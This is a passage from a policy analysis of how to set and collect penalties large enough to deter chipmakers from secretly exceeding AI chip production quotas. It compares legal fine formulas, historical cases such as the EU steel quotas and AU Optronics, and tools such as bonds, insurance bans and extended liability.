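Basing the ceiling on victims' losses is unlikely to help. The main danger from breaking a quota is a more powerful AI system than the agreement intended, and nobody loses money merely because that danger grows. Lawful chip sellers might lose revenue if the extra supply lowered prices. The earlier estimate of that loss for a seller of Nvidia's size was $4.4 billion, and a ceiling of twice the loss would be lower than one of twice the gain.

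### Twice the value of the transaction

American export law avoids the need to estimate profit. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil penalty for each violation at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The Commerce Department can impose the penalty itself, without a jury and without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the law. Because this makes violations easier to prove, it raises p and so reduces the fine needed to deter them.

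The seller's covert sales of $6.1 billion give a maximum of $12.25 billion, which deters the $5 billion run if p is above 0.41. If the price of an accelerator is P and its cost C, the minimum p is

(P − C) / 2P.

This minimum approaches 0.5 as the profit margin grows. It would be 0.47 at triple the price, so a stricter quota would make the formula slightly less effective.

The result depends heavily on which transaction counts. The foundry would have sold 11,700 wafers at about $17,000 each, or $199 million. Twice that is about $0.4 billion, less than a tenth of the gain. A quota law would have to base the ceiling on the value of the finished accelerators for everyone who took part, and set a value, such as the market price, for chips that a company like Google keeps for its own use.

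### Turnover caps in Taiwan, South Korea and China

Most advanced chips come from East Asia, so the laws there matter more than the EU's. No East Asian law covers AI chip quotas, and the region's competition rules are the closest equivalent to the EU cap.

Taiwan's Fair Trade Act allows a fine of up to 10 percent of a company's sales in the previous financial year for serious cartel offences. For a company of TSMC's size, the maximum is the same $17.5 billion. If an offender's gain is larger than the maximum fine, Taiwan's Administrative Penalty Act lets the authority exceed the maximum, up to the amount of the gain. With a $1 billion cap and a $5 billion gain, the limit would rise to $5 billion. Breaking the quota would still be profitable on average unless detection was certain.

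South Korea's competition law limits cartel fines by the sales that the offence affected, not by total turnover. Amendments that took effect at the end of 2021 doubled the limit from 10 to 20 percent. If a seller exceeded its quota by 3 percent and only the covert accelerators counted as affected sales, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. If all the AI chips it sold during the breach counted, the affected sales would be about $210 billion and the maximum about $42 billion. The choice of definition would change the maximum far more than raising the rate to 30 percent would.

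Under China's Anti-Monopoly Law, the authorities confiscate illegal gains and impose a fine of 1 to 10 percent of the previous year's sales. Since the law was amended in 2022, they have been able to multiply the fine by two to five in especially serious cases, for a maximum of 50 percent of sales. At that maximum, the small maker could lose its $5 billion gain plus $5 billion in fines, so it would break even at p = 0.5. The large maker's fine could reach $87.5 billion.

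Another Chinese law, the Export Control Law of 2020, goes further. A company that exports controlled goods without a licence, or beyond what its licence allows, loses its illegal income and can also pay a fine of five to ten times the value of the illegal business. Exceeding a licence closely resembles exceeding a quota. A fine of ten times the seller's $6.1 billion would be about $61 billion, more than the $50 billion payment needed when p is 0.1.

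Another way to raise a turnover cap is to count more years of turnover. Switzerland's limit is 10 percent of a company's Swiss turnover over three financial years, according to droit-bilingue.ch's unofficial text of the *Cartel Act Sanctions Ordinance* (2004). Three years of turnover at $175 billion a year would allow a fine of $52.5 billion, while three years at $10 billion would allow only $3 billion. Counting only domestic sales, as Switzerland does, would be a mistake in Taiwan because TSMC earns most of its revenue from foreign customers.

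### A fixed sum for each excess chip

The simplest formula charges a set amount for each unit above the quota. The European Community used one for steel in the 1980s, and the EU's carbon market uses one today. Companies pay €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of carbon dioxide not covered by an allowance, and they must also hand over the missing allowances the next year. US rules implementing the Montreal Protocol treat each kilogram of an ozone-depleting substance produced above a company's allowance as a separate violation.

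If the fine were charged on each wafer over the quota, investigators would have to prove only how many chips a company made, not what it earned. The fine would have no upper limit, but a company that exceeded its quota by a few chips through an honest mistake would pay little, so the fine would stay in proportion to the breach without a turnover cap.

The sum has to be high enough to account for the price the quota creates. The table gives the amount per accelerator that cancels the expected gain from breaking the quota.

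| Price per accelerator | Fine per accelerator at p = 0.5 | Fine per accelerator at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $57,200 | $143,000 |
| $70,000 | $127,200 | $318,000 |
| $105,000 | $197,200 | $493,000 |

A legislature that set the fine at $60,000 per chip when chips sold for $35,000 would find it too low once prices doubled. It could avoid frequent amendments by setting the fine as a multiple of the current market price. The profit on a chip is always less than its price, so a fine of five times the price would deter at p of 0.2 however scarce chips became. Alternatively, the legislature could start with a very high fixed sum. At $500,000 per accelerator, the fine for the 175,000 accelerators in the example would be $87.5 billion.

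The carbon market's second rule would also work for chips. If the authorities deducted 11,700 wafers from the company's next quota, total output over the two periods would return to what the agreement allowed. The company would lose the profit on those lawful wafers, but a foundry earning the ordinary $11,300 on each would lose only $132 million.

The table below compares all the formulas on the $5 billion run, assuming that the company can pay, that it still has the gain where the law confiscates it, and that authorities impose the maximum.

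| Formula | Company | Largest total payment | p must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of turnover (EU, Taiwan) | Large maker | $17.5 billion | 0.29 |
| 10 percent of turnover (EU) | Small maker | $1 billion | Cannot deter |
| 20 percent of covert sales (South Korea) | Seller | $1.2 billion | Cannot deter |
| Twice the gain (US crimes) | Any participant | $10 billion | 0.5 |
| Twice the transaction value (US exports) | Seller | $12.25 billion | 0.41 |
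| Twice the transaction value (US exports) | Foundry | $0.4 billion | Cannot deter |
| Gain plus 50 percent of turnover (China, cartels) | Large maker | $92.5 billion | 0.05 |
| Gain plus 50 percent of turnover (China, cartels) | Small maker | $10 billion | 0.5 |
| Gain plus ten times sales (China, exports) | Seller | $66 billion | 0.08 |
| $500,000 per excess accelerator | Any participant | $87.5 billion | 0.06 |

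A fixed sum per accelerator or a Chinese-style multiple would remove the legal ceiling as an obstacle to deterring the large maker, because TSMC could pay $25 billion or $50 billion if the law required it. Allowing an $87.5 billion fine would threaten the small maker no more than allowing a $13 billion one, which would already equal the value of its whole business plus the covert gain.

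## What courts and governments impose and collect

A legal maximum of $50 billion won't deter companies that expect to pay a small fraction of it. They have good reason to expect that, because courts and regulators have usually imposed far less than the law allowed.

### How close EU fines come to the cap

Statistics from the European Commission (2021) show the fines companies paid as a share of worldwide turnover in cartel cases decided under its 2006 guidelines. They cover 361 fines up to April 2021 and leave out companies that escaped a fine by reporting the cartel first. The last two columns show what each of the two example companies would pay at the top of each band.

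| Fine as a share of worldwide turnover | Number of fines | Share of all fines | Large maker would pay at most | Small maker would pay at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 199 | 55% | $1.75 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 1 to 2% | 42 | 12% | $3.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 2 to 5% | 53 | 15% | $8.75 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 5 to 9% | 42 | 12% | $15.75 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 9 to 10% | 25 | 7% | $17.5 billion | $1 billion |

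If the chance of detection is 50 percent, it would take a fine of $10 billion, or 5.7 percent of turnover, to deter the large maker from the $5 billion run. Fewer than a fifth of the fines reached that share of turnover.

Much of the gap arises because the Commission starts from sales of the affected product in Europe, while the 10 percent cap is based on a company's total worldwide sales. *EU competition rules on cartels*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May with data to 2017, lists Daimler's €1,009 million fine in the trucks cartel as the highest on any single company. That was 0.7 percent of Daimler's turnover of about €149 billion in the year before the decision. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* covers the Commission's €2.95 billion fine on Google in 2025, which was about 1 percent of the yearly revenue of Google's parent company.

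The Commission also usually sets its starting rates well below the maximum. *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* (Gentile, Reims and Petrov, 2021) reviews its decisions up to mid-2020. The guidelines allow a starting rate of up to 30 percent of relevant sales, but most cartels got 15 to 17 percent and the highest rate was 25 percent. The Commission nearly always set the one-off entry fee at the same rate. It can also multiply the fine for very large companies, and it usually chose a multiplier of 1.1 or 1.2.

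Under these habits, the seller in the $5 billion example would pay a much smaller fine than the 55 percent of sales that the guidelines permit for a one-year offence. A starting rate and an entry fee of 16 percent each on $6.1 billion of covert sales come to about $1.95 billion. A multiplier of 1.2 raises that to $2.34 billion, and the standard 10 percent discount for settling lowers it to $2.1 billion. The seller would keep more than half its gain even if it were certain to be caught.

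The Commission has the power to raise a fine above the illegal gain, but Gentile and colleagues found no case in which it had relied on that power.

Discounts for cooperation reduce fines by even more. Veljanovski (2023), in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission’s Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019*, counted 272 companies that together paid about €16.3 billion. The Commission waived another €17.8 billion in return for evidence and settlements, more than half of what it would otherwise have charged. These discounts encourage companies to report cartels. In all but two of the cartels, at least one whistleblowing company received full immunity, and Veljanovski concludes that the Commission relied exclusively on whistleblowers to find cartels. A quota inspectorate with its own staff inside the factories could find violations itself, so it would need to waive less in fines.

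In 2010 the European Commission fined nine makers of memory chips a total of €331 million for fixing prices, in its first cartel settlement. The cartel included today's three makers of high-bandwidth memory: Samsung and Hynix, which were fined, and Micron, which paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

The cap of 10 percent of turnover accounts for much of the reduction in specialised firms' fines. Veljanovski found that it lowered the fines of 54 firms, about a fifth of the total. It would probably lower the small maker's fine too.

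Companies also pay late, which makes a fine cheaper. From 2017 to 2019, the average investigation took 5.5 years, up from 3.8 years earlier in the decade. Appeals add time, although a company that appeals to the EU courts must provide a bank guarantee for the fine plus interest.

The EU courts have upheld most of the antitrust fines the Commission imposes. According to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024), they upheld about €37 billion of the more than €42 billion imposed between May 2004 and August 2024. National courts can be less predictable. In 2025, a court in Düsseldorf cut the fines on a group of German aluminium forging companies by roughly 80 percent. The fines had originally totalled about €175 million, including those on ten employees. According to Mondaq's *Cartel Intel Updates From Our EMEA Network*, that court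 rarely reduces fines at all.

Under the EU guidelines, the Commission can lower a fine if public authorities encouraged the illegal conduct. Gentile and colleagues found that it had done so in one cartel case, air freight, where it took 10 percent off every airline's fine because some countries' regulations had encouraged parts of the scheme. This discount would matter more for chips than it has for cartels, because a government that wanted more chips than the agreement allowed might encourage its foundry to exceed the quota, and the foundry could then argue for a smaller fine.

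### Companies that say they cannot pay

Point 35 of the 2006 guidelines lets the Commission reduce a fine that would threaten a company's survival. A loss-making year is not enough, because every struggling offender would then pay less than its healthy competitors.

The Commission seldom reduces a fine because a company says it cannot pay. Ten of the 272 companies in Veljanovski's study received such a reduction, and fewer than one applicant in five succeeds. Gentile and colleagues note that the Commission has published almost nothing about how it reached these decisions. This protects confidential accounts, but other companies cannot tell how weak their finances would have to look to qualify.

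Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, which American courts follow, a judge may fine a company less than the normal minimum only if it cannot pay that minimum now and probably could not pay it in reasonable instalments either. The judge may reduce the fine only as far as necessary to avoid substantially jeopardising the company's survival. Instalments can run for up to five years, and a judge can waive the interest for a company that cannot afford it. At an 8 percent return, paying $10 billion in five equal yearly instalments without interest costs a company about $8 billion in today's money.

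Under the guidelines, by contrast, if a company exists mainly to commit crimes, the judge should set the fine high enough to take all its net assets. This rule would cover a trading company created to sell covert accelerators, though it might own very little by the time it was fined.

American prosecutors decide much of what a company is fined before a judge sees the case, because most corporate cases end in a negotiated plea or settlement. A 2019 Justice Department memorandum lists what they should weigh when a company claims it cannot pay, including effects on others such as layoffs and product shortages. The obvious argument for any advanced foundry would be that a large fine would cause chip shortages.

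TSMC is too rich to argue that a fine at the EU cap would threaten its survival. The small maker could argue this convincingly, and authorities following these rules would lower its fine to roughly the $4 billion it could raise without selling the business. That is less than it would gain by breaking the quota.

### Who else bears the cost

Coffee, who described the deterrence trap, also explained why judges may refuse to impose a fine that a company could afford. A corporation's money belongs to its owners and creditors, so a severe fine hurts people he called "relatively blameless". The managers who ordered the crime may have left years earlier. Small shareholders lose part of their savings, workers may lose their jobs, and customers may face higher prices. He called this the overspill problem and expected courts to respond by nullifying heavy penalties, which means declining to impose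 them even when the law permits it.

The effect on customers would be a major issue in a case against a foundry. TSMC could recover a $10 billion fine by raising all its prices by about 6 percent for one year, roughly the increase it reportedly made in the second half of 2026. Economists would object that the fine still hurts TSMC, because it could have raised its prices and kept the money if it had obeyed the quota. A judge might still hesitate to approve a fine that is passed on to every buyer of phones and laptops.

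Much of the fear about job losses comes from the case of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 85,000 employees worldwide. It collapsed in 2002 after the US government prosecuted it for obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. Andersen's collapse was unusual because its business depended on trust. Companies could not easily hire a convicted auditor, but a phone maker can still use a convicted foundry's chips.

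Markoff's result is better evidence that conviction itself does not put companies out of business, and it does not prove that a very large fine would be harmless. Prosecutors may have avoided convicting the most fragile companies, and most of the fines in those cases were far smaller than $10 billion. The result suggests that courts have been too cautious about firms like TSMC, but it is much weaker evidence about a firm that owes more than it is worth.

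### Steel quotas in the 1980s

The closest precedent for a chip quota is the European Community's limit on steel production. Demand for steel slumped in the late 1970s, and a voluntary scheme to restrict output broke down in the summer of 1980. That October, the European Commission declared a "manifest crisis" under Article 58 of the treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, which allowed it to set compulsory production quotas for individual steelmakers each quarter. The system lasted until 1988.

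The steel quotas were meant to support prices and keep steelmakers in business while they closed old plants. Because the quotas raised the price of steel, each company could gain by producing more while its competitors stayed within their limits. A chip quota would have a different aim, but chipmakers would face the same temptation.

Article 58 allowed fines up to the full value of the steel produced over the quota. The Commission's implementing rules set a normal rate of 75 European currency units (the ECU, a forerunner of the euro) for each excess tonne. The Commission could charge up to double that rate for large or repeated overruns.

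The rate was easy to apply but did not vary with what a mill gained by exceeding its quota. If a tonne sold for 300 ECU and the extra ore, coal and energy cost 200, a mill that had already paid for its furnaces would earn 100 ECU by making one more tonne. A 75 ECU fine would leave it better off even if the Commission caught every excess tonne. A newer mill with lower running costs would have had a stronger reason to cheat.

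Klöckner-Werke, a private West German steelmaker, had built a large modern mill at Bremen and needed high output to cover the cost. The European Commission based quotas on past production, which Klöckner considered unfair because its new plant had been running far below capacity. Klöckner exceeded its quotas, the Commission fined it, and the company challenged both the quotas and the fines in the European Court of Justice.

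The Court decided a group of these cases in May 1983, largely in the Commission's favor. It held that the Commission did not have to guarantee every company enough output to be profitable by that company's own standards. A chipmaker that had just built an expensive factory would probably make Klöckner's argument. A quota law could settle the point in advance by stating how new factories count.

Another German steelmaker, Thyssen, claimed that Commission officials had assured it they would not fine it for a particular overrun. The Court held that no official can validly promise not to apply Community law. The dispute suggests that companies saw the quotas as something to negotiate with officials.

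After a judgment settled what a company owed, the fine still had to be collected. The Commission had no bailiffs, so the treaty left enforcement to each country's own legal procedures. Governments therefore had a part in collecting fines from steelmakers they were also trying to save.

The steel ceiling would be too low for chips. The covert accelerators are worth $6.1 billion and the seller gains $5 billion from them, so even a fine equal to their full value would deter the seller only if p were above 0.82. Profit margins on steel were much thinner, so the same formula left far more room for a deterrent fine. The weak point in the steel system was that the Commission usually set fines well below the ceiling.

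### AU Optronics

In March 2012, a jury in San Francisco convicted the Taiwanese panel maker AU Optronics and two of its executives of price fixing, in a case where the maximum fine was high. From 2001 to 2006, the company and its competitors had met regularly, often in Taipei hotels, to fix the prices of panels for computers and televisions. Most of the others pleaded guilty, but AU Optronics went to trial.

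The jury also found that the conspirators had together gained at least $500 million. A fine could be twice that gain, so the maximum was $1 billion, and prosecutors asked for the full amount. The Sentencing Guidelines gave a range of $936 million to $1.87 billion, which was two to four times 20 percent of the company's $2.34 billion in affected sales.

In September 2012, Judge Susan Illston imposed a $500 million fine, half what prosecutors wanted and well below the guideline range. She also put the company on probation for three years under an outside monitor and sent the two executives to prison for three years each.

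AU Optronics was similar in size to the small maker, with sales of about $12 billion to $13 billion in 2011, when it lost about $2 billion. The fine was 4 percent of its sales, and the company survived it, which is some evidence that it could have paid more. The fine matched the largest that any company had paid until then for breaking American competition law, which was Hoffmann-La Roche's in 1999.

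A prosecutor who seeks the maximum fine for a covert wafer run should expect a similar result. If a court found a $5 billion gain and imposed half of the $10 billion maximum, the fine would only equal the gain, and any chance of escaping detection would make the run profitable on average. But AU Optronics was one of eight companies fined in the investigation, and together they paid about $1.4 billion, nearly three times the minimum gain that the jury found. Courts might likewise collect more for a covert run by fining the designer, the foundry and the packager than by fining only one of them.

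### Carmakers and the 2025 emissions target

The EU also fines carmakers under a formula much like a fixed fine per excess chip. Each manufacturer has a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars it sells. If it exceeds the target, then for every car it registered that year it pays €95 for each gram per kilometre above the target. A company that exceeded its target by 10 grams per kilometre and registered a million cars would owe €950 million.

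Small breaches under this system did cost companies money. Volkswagen said in January 2021 that it had narrowly missed its 2020 target and expected a fine of more than €100 million. Other manufacturers avoided fines by paying competitors with cleaner fleets to have both companies' cars counted together.

The target for 2025 was about 15 percent stricter than the 2021 level, and sales of electric cars were growing more slowly than the industry had planned. Manufacturers warned that they could owe about €15 billion in fines. This was their own estimate, and it assumed that electric cars' share of sales would not grow.

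In March 2025, the Commission announced that it would change the rule to let manufacturers meet the target on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of in each year. The European Parliament and the member states approved the change in May, and it became law in June, before anyone had calculated fines for 2025.

The EU postponed the penalty but kept the target, so carmakers still have to make up any shortfall by the end of 2027. Governments can have good reasons to adjust a rule when circumstances change, but for deterrence, the timing of the change matters more than whether it was justified. Companies that had invested early in electric cars lost some of their advantage over those that had not, and all of them learned that a large fine can be postponed when it threatens an important industry.

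A chip quota would face the same pressure. If several foundries expected to exceed it, they could lobby together to have it raised, and a higher quota would make their extra wafers lawful without anyone waiving a fine. But a company that made one secret run could not ask for relief without revealing it.

### When a state pays the money back

A government can also leave a fine in place and return the money by another route. Suppose a company expects to get back a share r of whatever it pays, through grants, cheap loans or new orders. The deterrence test becomes

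p × (1 − r) × F > G.

With p at 0.5 and a $10 billion fine, a company that expects to recover 40 percent of the fine faces an average loss of $3 billion. To deter the $5 billion run, the fine would have to be above $16.7 billion. Raising the fine adds no deterrence beyond the largest loss the government will let the company bear. If a state would step in once its foundry had lost $4 billion, the foundry is judgment-proof above that amount, however much cash it has.

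A refund paid as a grant two years after a fine could look like ordinary industrial policy, because governments already subsidise chipmakers on this scale. In 2024 the United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for its factories in Arizona, more than the smallest payment in the example.

A state can return a fine more cheaply if it collected the money itself. If Taiwan fined TSMC $10 billion and then gave it $10 billion in subsidies, the Taiwanese treasury would break even. The EU partly avoids this problem. According to the European Commission, fines go into the general EU budget and reduce what all the member states contribute the following year, so a country that reimbursed its own company would bear nearly the whole cost. Paying chip fines into a common fund would make reimbursement similarly expensive.

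A state that owns part of a chipmaker has less reason to fine it, because the company still pays the whole fine but the state loses part of that money through its shares. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6.4 percent of TSMC. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive under government programmes. State-owned investors are also among the largest shareholders in SMIC. On a $10 billion fine, Taiwan would lose about $0.6 billion through its TSMC shares, and the United States would lose about $1 billion through its Intel shares.

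Those stakes give governments less reason to protect a national chipmaker than jobs, exports and military supply do. Full ownership matters more. In the 1980s, the British, French and Italian governments owned much of their steel industries and covered the losses, so taxpayers ultimately paid a state steelmaker's fines. Klöckner complained that its subsidised competitors were under less pressure to make a profit.

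### The largest penalties so far

Worldwide cartel fines came to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026). The $5 billion run would gain more than that. The $50 billion payment needed when p is 0.1 is more than the €42 billion (about $46 billion at $1.10 to the euro) that the Commission imposed in two decades of antitrust enforcement.

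Penalties for other offences have been larger.

| Company and year | Amount | Offence |
|---|---|---|
| BP, 2016 | $20.8 billion | Deepwater Horizon oil spill |
| Bank of America, 2014 | $16.65 billion | Misleading investors about mortgage securities |
| BNP Paribas, 2014 | $8.97 billion | Breaking US sanctions |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | $4.3 billion | Cheating on diesel emissions tests |
| AU Optronics, 2012 | $0.5 billion | Fixing the price of display panels |

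These sums include more than fines. BP's settlement, with payments spread over more than 15 years, included compensation to Gulf Coast states and for environmental damage. Only $5.5 billion of it was a civil penalty under the Clean Water Act. About $7 billion of Bank of America's total was relief for homeowners and communities.

The table contains a precedent for the $5.6 billion payment and, if compensation counts, two for the $10 billion one. The $25 billion payment is larger than anything in the table. Companies' ability to pay was not always what limited these amounts, since BP remained in business after the spill cost it about $65 billion in total, including the clean-up and private claims.

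BNP Paribas is the most useful comparison for a chip quota. The French bank had hidden transactions for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and investigators had to uncover them. Nearly all of the $8.97 billion penalty was forfeiture, calculated from the illegal transactions rather than the bank's profit on them. French ministers objected publicly and President François Hollande raised the case with Barack Obama, but the bank pleaded guilty and paid. Its net profit for 2014 fell to €157 million.

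The United States could insist because an international bank needs access to dollar payments. It would have less leverage over TSMC, since cutting off TSMC would also cut off the American companies that depend on its chips.

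## Making larger penalties collectable: bonds, wider liability and payment in shares

A government that doubts it could collect a large fine can ask for the money in advance. A quota law could require each chipmaker to post a bond to get a licence to produce AI chips. The chipmaker would deposit a sum with an independent body, or provide a guarantee for it, and would forfeit the sum if the authorities proved that it had secretly produced wafers.

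### A bond paid in advance

A bond mainly helps to overcome authorities' reluctance to collect large penalties. Once a neutral party holds the money in escrow, the chipmaker can't move it, and no government has to seize assets from a company it wants to protect. Forfeited bonds, like fines, should go into a common fund so that governments can't cheaply refund them. Governments could still lobby inspectors to find no breach, so some political pressure would shift from collecting the money to proving the case.

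A bond raises the legal ceiling on penalties only if the law treats forfeited bonds separately from fines. Under an EU-style cap that counted both, the large maker could lose no more than $17.5 billion in total.

The bond has to equal the payment needed to deter a violation, G / p. A chipmaker that obeys gets the bond back, so its cost is the difference between what the money could earn elsewhere and what it earns in escrow. The table uses assumed returns of 4 percent in escrow and 8 percent elsewhere, so the yearly cost is 4 percent of the bond. As before, the large maker earns about $260 million a day and the small maker $0.8 billion a year.

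| Bond | Detection probability p | Yearly cost of holding it | Days of the large maker's profit | Share of the small maker's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.6 billion | 0.9 | $0.22 billion | 0.9 | 28% |
| $10 billion | 0.5 | $0.4 billion | 1.5 | 50% |
| $25 billion | 0.2 | $1 billion | 3.8 | 125% |
| $50 billion | 0.1 | $2 billion | 7.7 | 250% |

TSMC could post any of these bonds from the $110 billion it holds in cash and securities. The cost would probably be lower than the table shows, because that money is unlikely to be earning 8 percent.

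The small maker could not post any of these bonds. It can raise $4 billion at most, and a bond of that size would use up all its cash. At p of 0.5, a $4 billion bond would still deter any run of fewer than about 4,700 wafers, which would earn less than $2 billion.

Regulators could also base the bond on how many covert wafers a plant could make. If the small maker had room for only 2,000 extra wafers, it could gain at most about $860 million at a price of $35,000 per accelerator. With p at 0.5, the bond would be $1.7 billion, which the company could post at a cost of about 9 percent of its yearly profit. If chip prices doubled, the bond would have to rise to $3.8 billion, so regulators would need to recalculate it whenever prices moved sharply.

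A company that lacks the cash for a penalty can pay a bank or insurer, known as the surety, to guarantee it. If the company breaks the quota, the surety pays the state and then claims the money back from the company. A surety that guaranteed $10 billion for the small maker could recover at most the $8 billion the business is worth, so it would lose at least $2 billion if it had to pay. It would therefore refuse, charge a high fee, or insist on counting the wafers itself.

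Inspections by the surety could make detection more likely. But a surety that discovered an over-quota run after it had happened would have a reason to keep quiet, because it would have to pay if anyone else found out. A quota law could remove that reason by cancelling most of the surety's debt if it reported the breach first.

### How bonds changed Texas oil drilling

The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas, where small oil companies often went bankrupt and left wells unplugged. A 2001 law required every driller to post a bond or buy equivalent cover. Boomhower (2019) measured the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

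The state's oil regulator, the Railroad Commission, assigns each company a month to renew its yearly licence. From March 2002, each company needed a bond by its next renewal. Some companies therefore needed one almost a year before others, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour, so Boomhower could compare the output of companies with and without bonds in the same month.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that about 15 percent of drillers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 9 percent the year before. The share that left rose from 16.5 to 28.3 percent among the smallest fifth, but only from 7.0 to 7.1 percent among the largest fifth. The smallest 80 percent of companies cut their output by about 5 percent when they became bonded, and the same comparison in neighbouring years found no clear effect.

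Environmental damage fell by much more. Companies leaving the industry abandoned 65 percent fewer unplugged wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent. Well blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig.

The blowout figure is the least certain because it compares the whole state before and after the law, and other changes could have contributed. Boomhower found a fall of 51 percent when using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, with a wide margin of error.

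Part of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set prices according to a driller's finances and safety record, and the companies with the worst records left the market. Most of their production went to larger firms with better records. Some production stopped, mostly from wells that were expensive to run.

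A bond would probably divide chipmakers in the same way, changing little about how TSMC operates and excluding companies too weak to obtain a guarantee. However, insurers could judge drillers by their past accidents and violations, while a chipmaker planning its first covert run would have a clean record. The gains in Texas also came largely from reducing carelessness, whereas a covert run is deliberate.

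Oil companies can also get around a bond requirement by selling the wells it covers. In the year the Texas rule took effect, the smallest 60 percent of firms transferred 15.6 percent of their leases to other operators, compared with 9 percent in neighbouring years. Many of those leases went to stronger companies, which was an improvement. But Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that across the United States, owners are especially likely to sell low-revenue wells to companies with less revenue, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. A chip bond should therefore be attached to the factory, so that nobody could buy or run it without posting one.

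Bonds can also be too small. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, Texas sets a driller's bond by its number of wells. After 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year, a campaigner predicted that taxpayers would have to pay to plug their wells. On federal land, the minimum bond for all of a company's wells in one state is $500,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). Boomhower roughly estimated the damage from one abandoned Texas well at $119,900, so the federal minimum would cover the damage from about four such wells. The federal government can demand a larger bond from a company with a history of violations, and a chip regulator should have the same power.

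### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

Another way to deal with companies that can't pay is to keep them out of the industry. A minimum asset rule would license a company to make AI chips only while its assets were worth at least a set amount. This would raise the fine that every licensed company could pay, but only by excluding poorer companies. It would cost a wealthy company nothing, because the money stays in the business. With a minimum of $10 billion, TSMC would qualify easily and the small maker would not.

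Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, modelled a minimum asset requirement for people who might cause accidents. The requirement keeps out those who have little to lose and so take the least care, but it also keeps out some whose activity is worth more than the harm it is likely to cause. Shavell found that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm, since people who could pay for nearly all of it already have almost the right incentives.

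In an earlier example, Shavell imagined a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected harm was only $100,000. A rule requiring operators to have $2 million of assets would exclude those with less, even if they were willing and able to pay the $100,000.

The disadvantage is smaller under a chip quota, because the agreement already fixes total output and regulators could give an excluded company's share to another manufacturer. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, also found that a stricter rule, banning everyone who could not pay in full, may be the best policy when people control how large the harm is rather than how likely it is. A chipmaker that decides how many covert wafers to make is closer to Kim and Koh's case than to Shavell's.

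Shavell (2002) adds that asset rules are useful only when the victims are not the company's own customers. A chip quota meets that condition, since an unmonitored AI system would endanger many people besides the chips' buyers.

The greater difficulty is diplomatic, because a country whose only advanced foundry fell below the minimum would be agreeing to close it by signing, and would probably refuse.

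Enforcement would be difficult too. Shavell's model assumes that the state can see what each person owns, but a chipmaker could meet the requirement when it applied for a licence and pay out the money a week later. The law would therefore need regular reports and limits on dividends and secured borrowing. Ordinary company law would not help much. When Shavell wrote in 1986, American states typically required no minimum capital to form a company, and Kentucky had abolished a minimum of $1,000.

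Compulsory insurance can raise smaller companies' costs, even though it looks like a way to keep them in the industry. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person can lose at most $100,000, so the expected cost is $1,000. If the law required $500,000 of cover, the premium would be $5,000.

Insurance also improves behaviour if the insurer can observe how careful the person is. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would then save the person $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance it would save them only $100. If the insurer cannot observe this, the insured person has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm.

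A covert wafer run is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose the small maker buys a policy that would pay a $10 billion fine. The insurer expects one policyholder in a hundred to be fined each year, so it charges $100 million. The small maker pays the same premium whether or not it cheats. If it makes the covert run, it keeps the $5 billion even if the authorities catch it, because the insurer pays the fine.

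An insurer that knew about the plan would charge an extra $5 billion, half of $10 billion, and the run would no longer be profitable. But the insurer could instead tell the inspectors.

A quota law should therefore forbid companies to insure against the fine. Some American courts might refuse to enforce such insurance anyway, because contracts covering conduct against public policy may be void, as Shavell notes. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, apparently because officials feared it would weaken deterrence. Surety bonds could remain legal, because the company must repay whatever the surety pays.

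### Making other companies liable

Extending liability to a chipmaker's partners can increase both the amount authorities can collect, because it adds the partners' assets, and the maximum legal fine, because the firms' turnover-based caps are added together.

The next table shows the effect on an EU-style 10 percent cap. The large designer has $148 billion in yearly sales, which was Nvidia's annualized rate for AI computing products in late 2025. The trading company's only sales are the $6.1 billion of covert accelerators.

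| Companies liable | Combined cap | p must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Small maker alone | $1 billion | Cannot deter |
| Small maker and trading company | $1.6 billion | Cannot deter |
| Small maker and large designer | $15.8 billion | 0.32 |
| Large maker and large designer | $32.3 billion | 0.15 |

Making a designer with enough sales liable too would allow a fine that could never deter otherwise to work whenever p is above about a third. If a trading company is involved, the law would have to extend liability to whoever owned or supplied it.

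According to Shavell, extending liability reduces risk to the extent that the added parties have assets at stake and can control the offender's actions. Parent companies usually meet both conditions, and a quota law could hold them liable, as EU competition law does. A chip designer can compare the wafers it ordered with the finished chips it received, but it might not know if a foundry made more chips from its design for someone else.

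Buyers have less influence over the factory, but they could check each accelerator's serial number against an official production register. A buyer that installed unregistered chips would share liability for the breach. A large cloud company with $400 billion in sales would add $40 billion to the combined cap.

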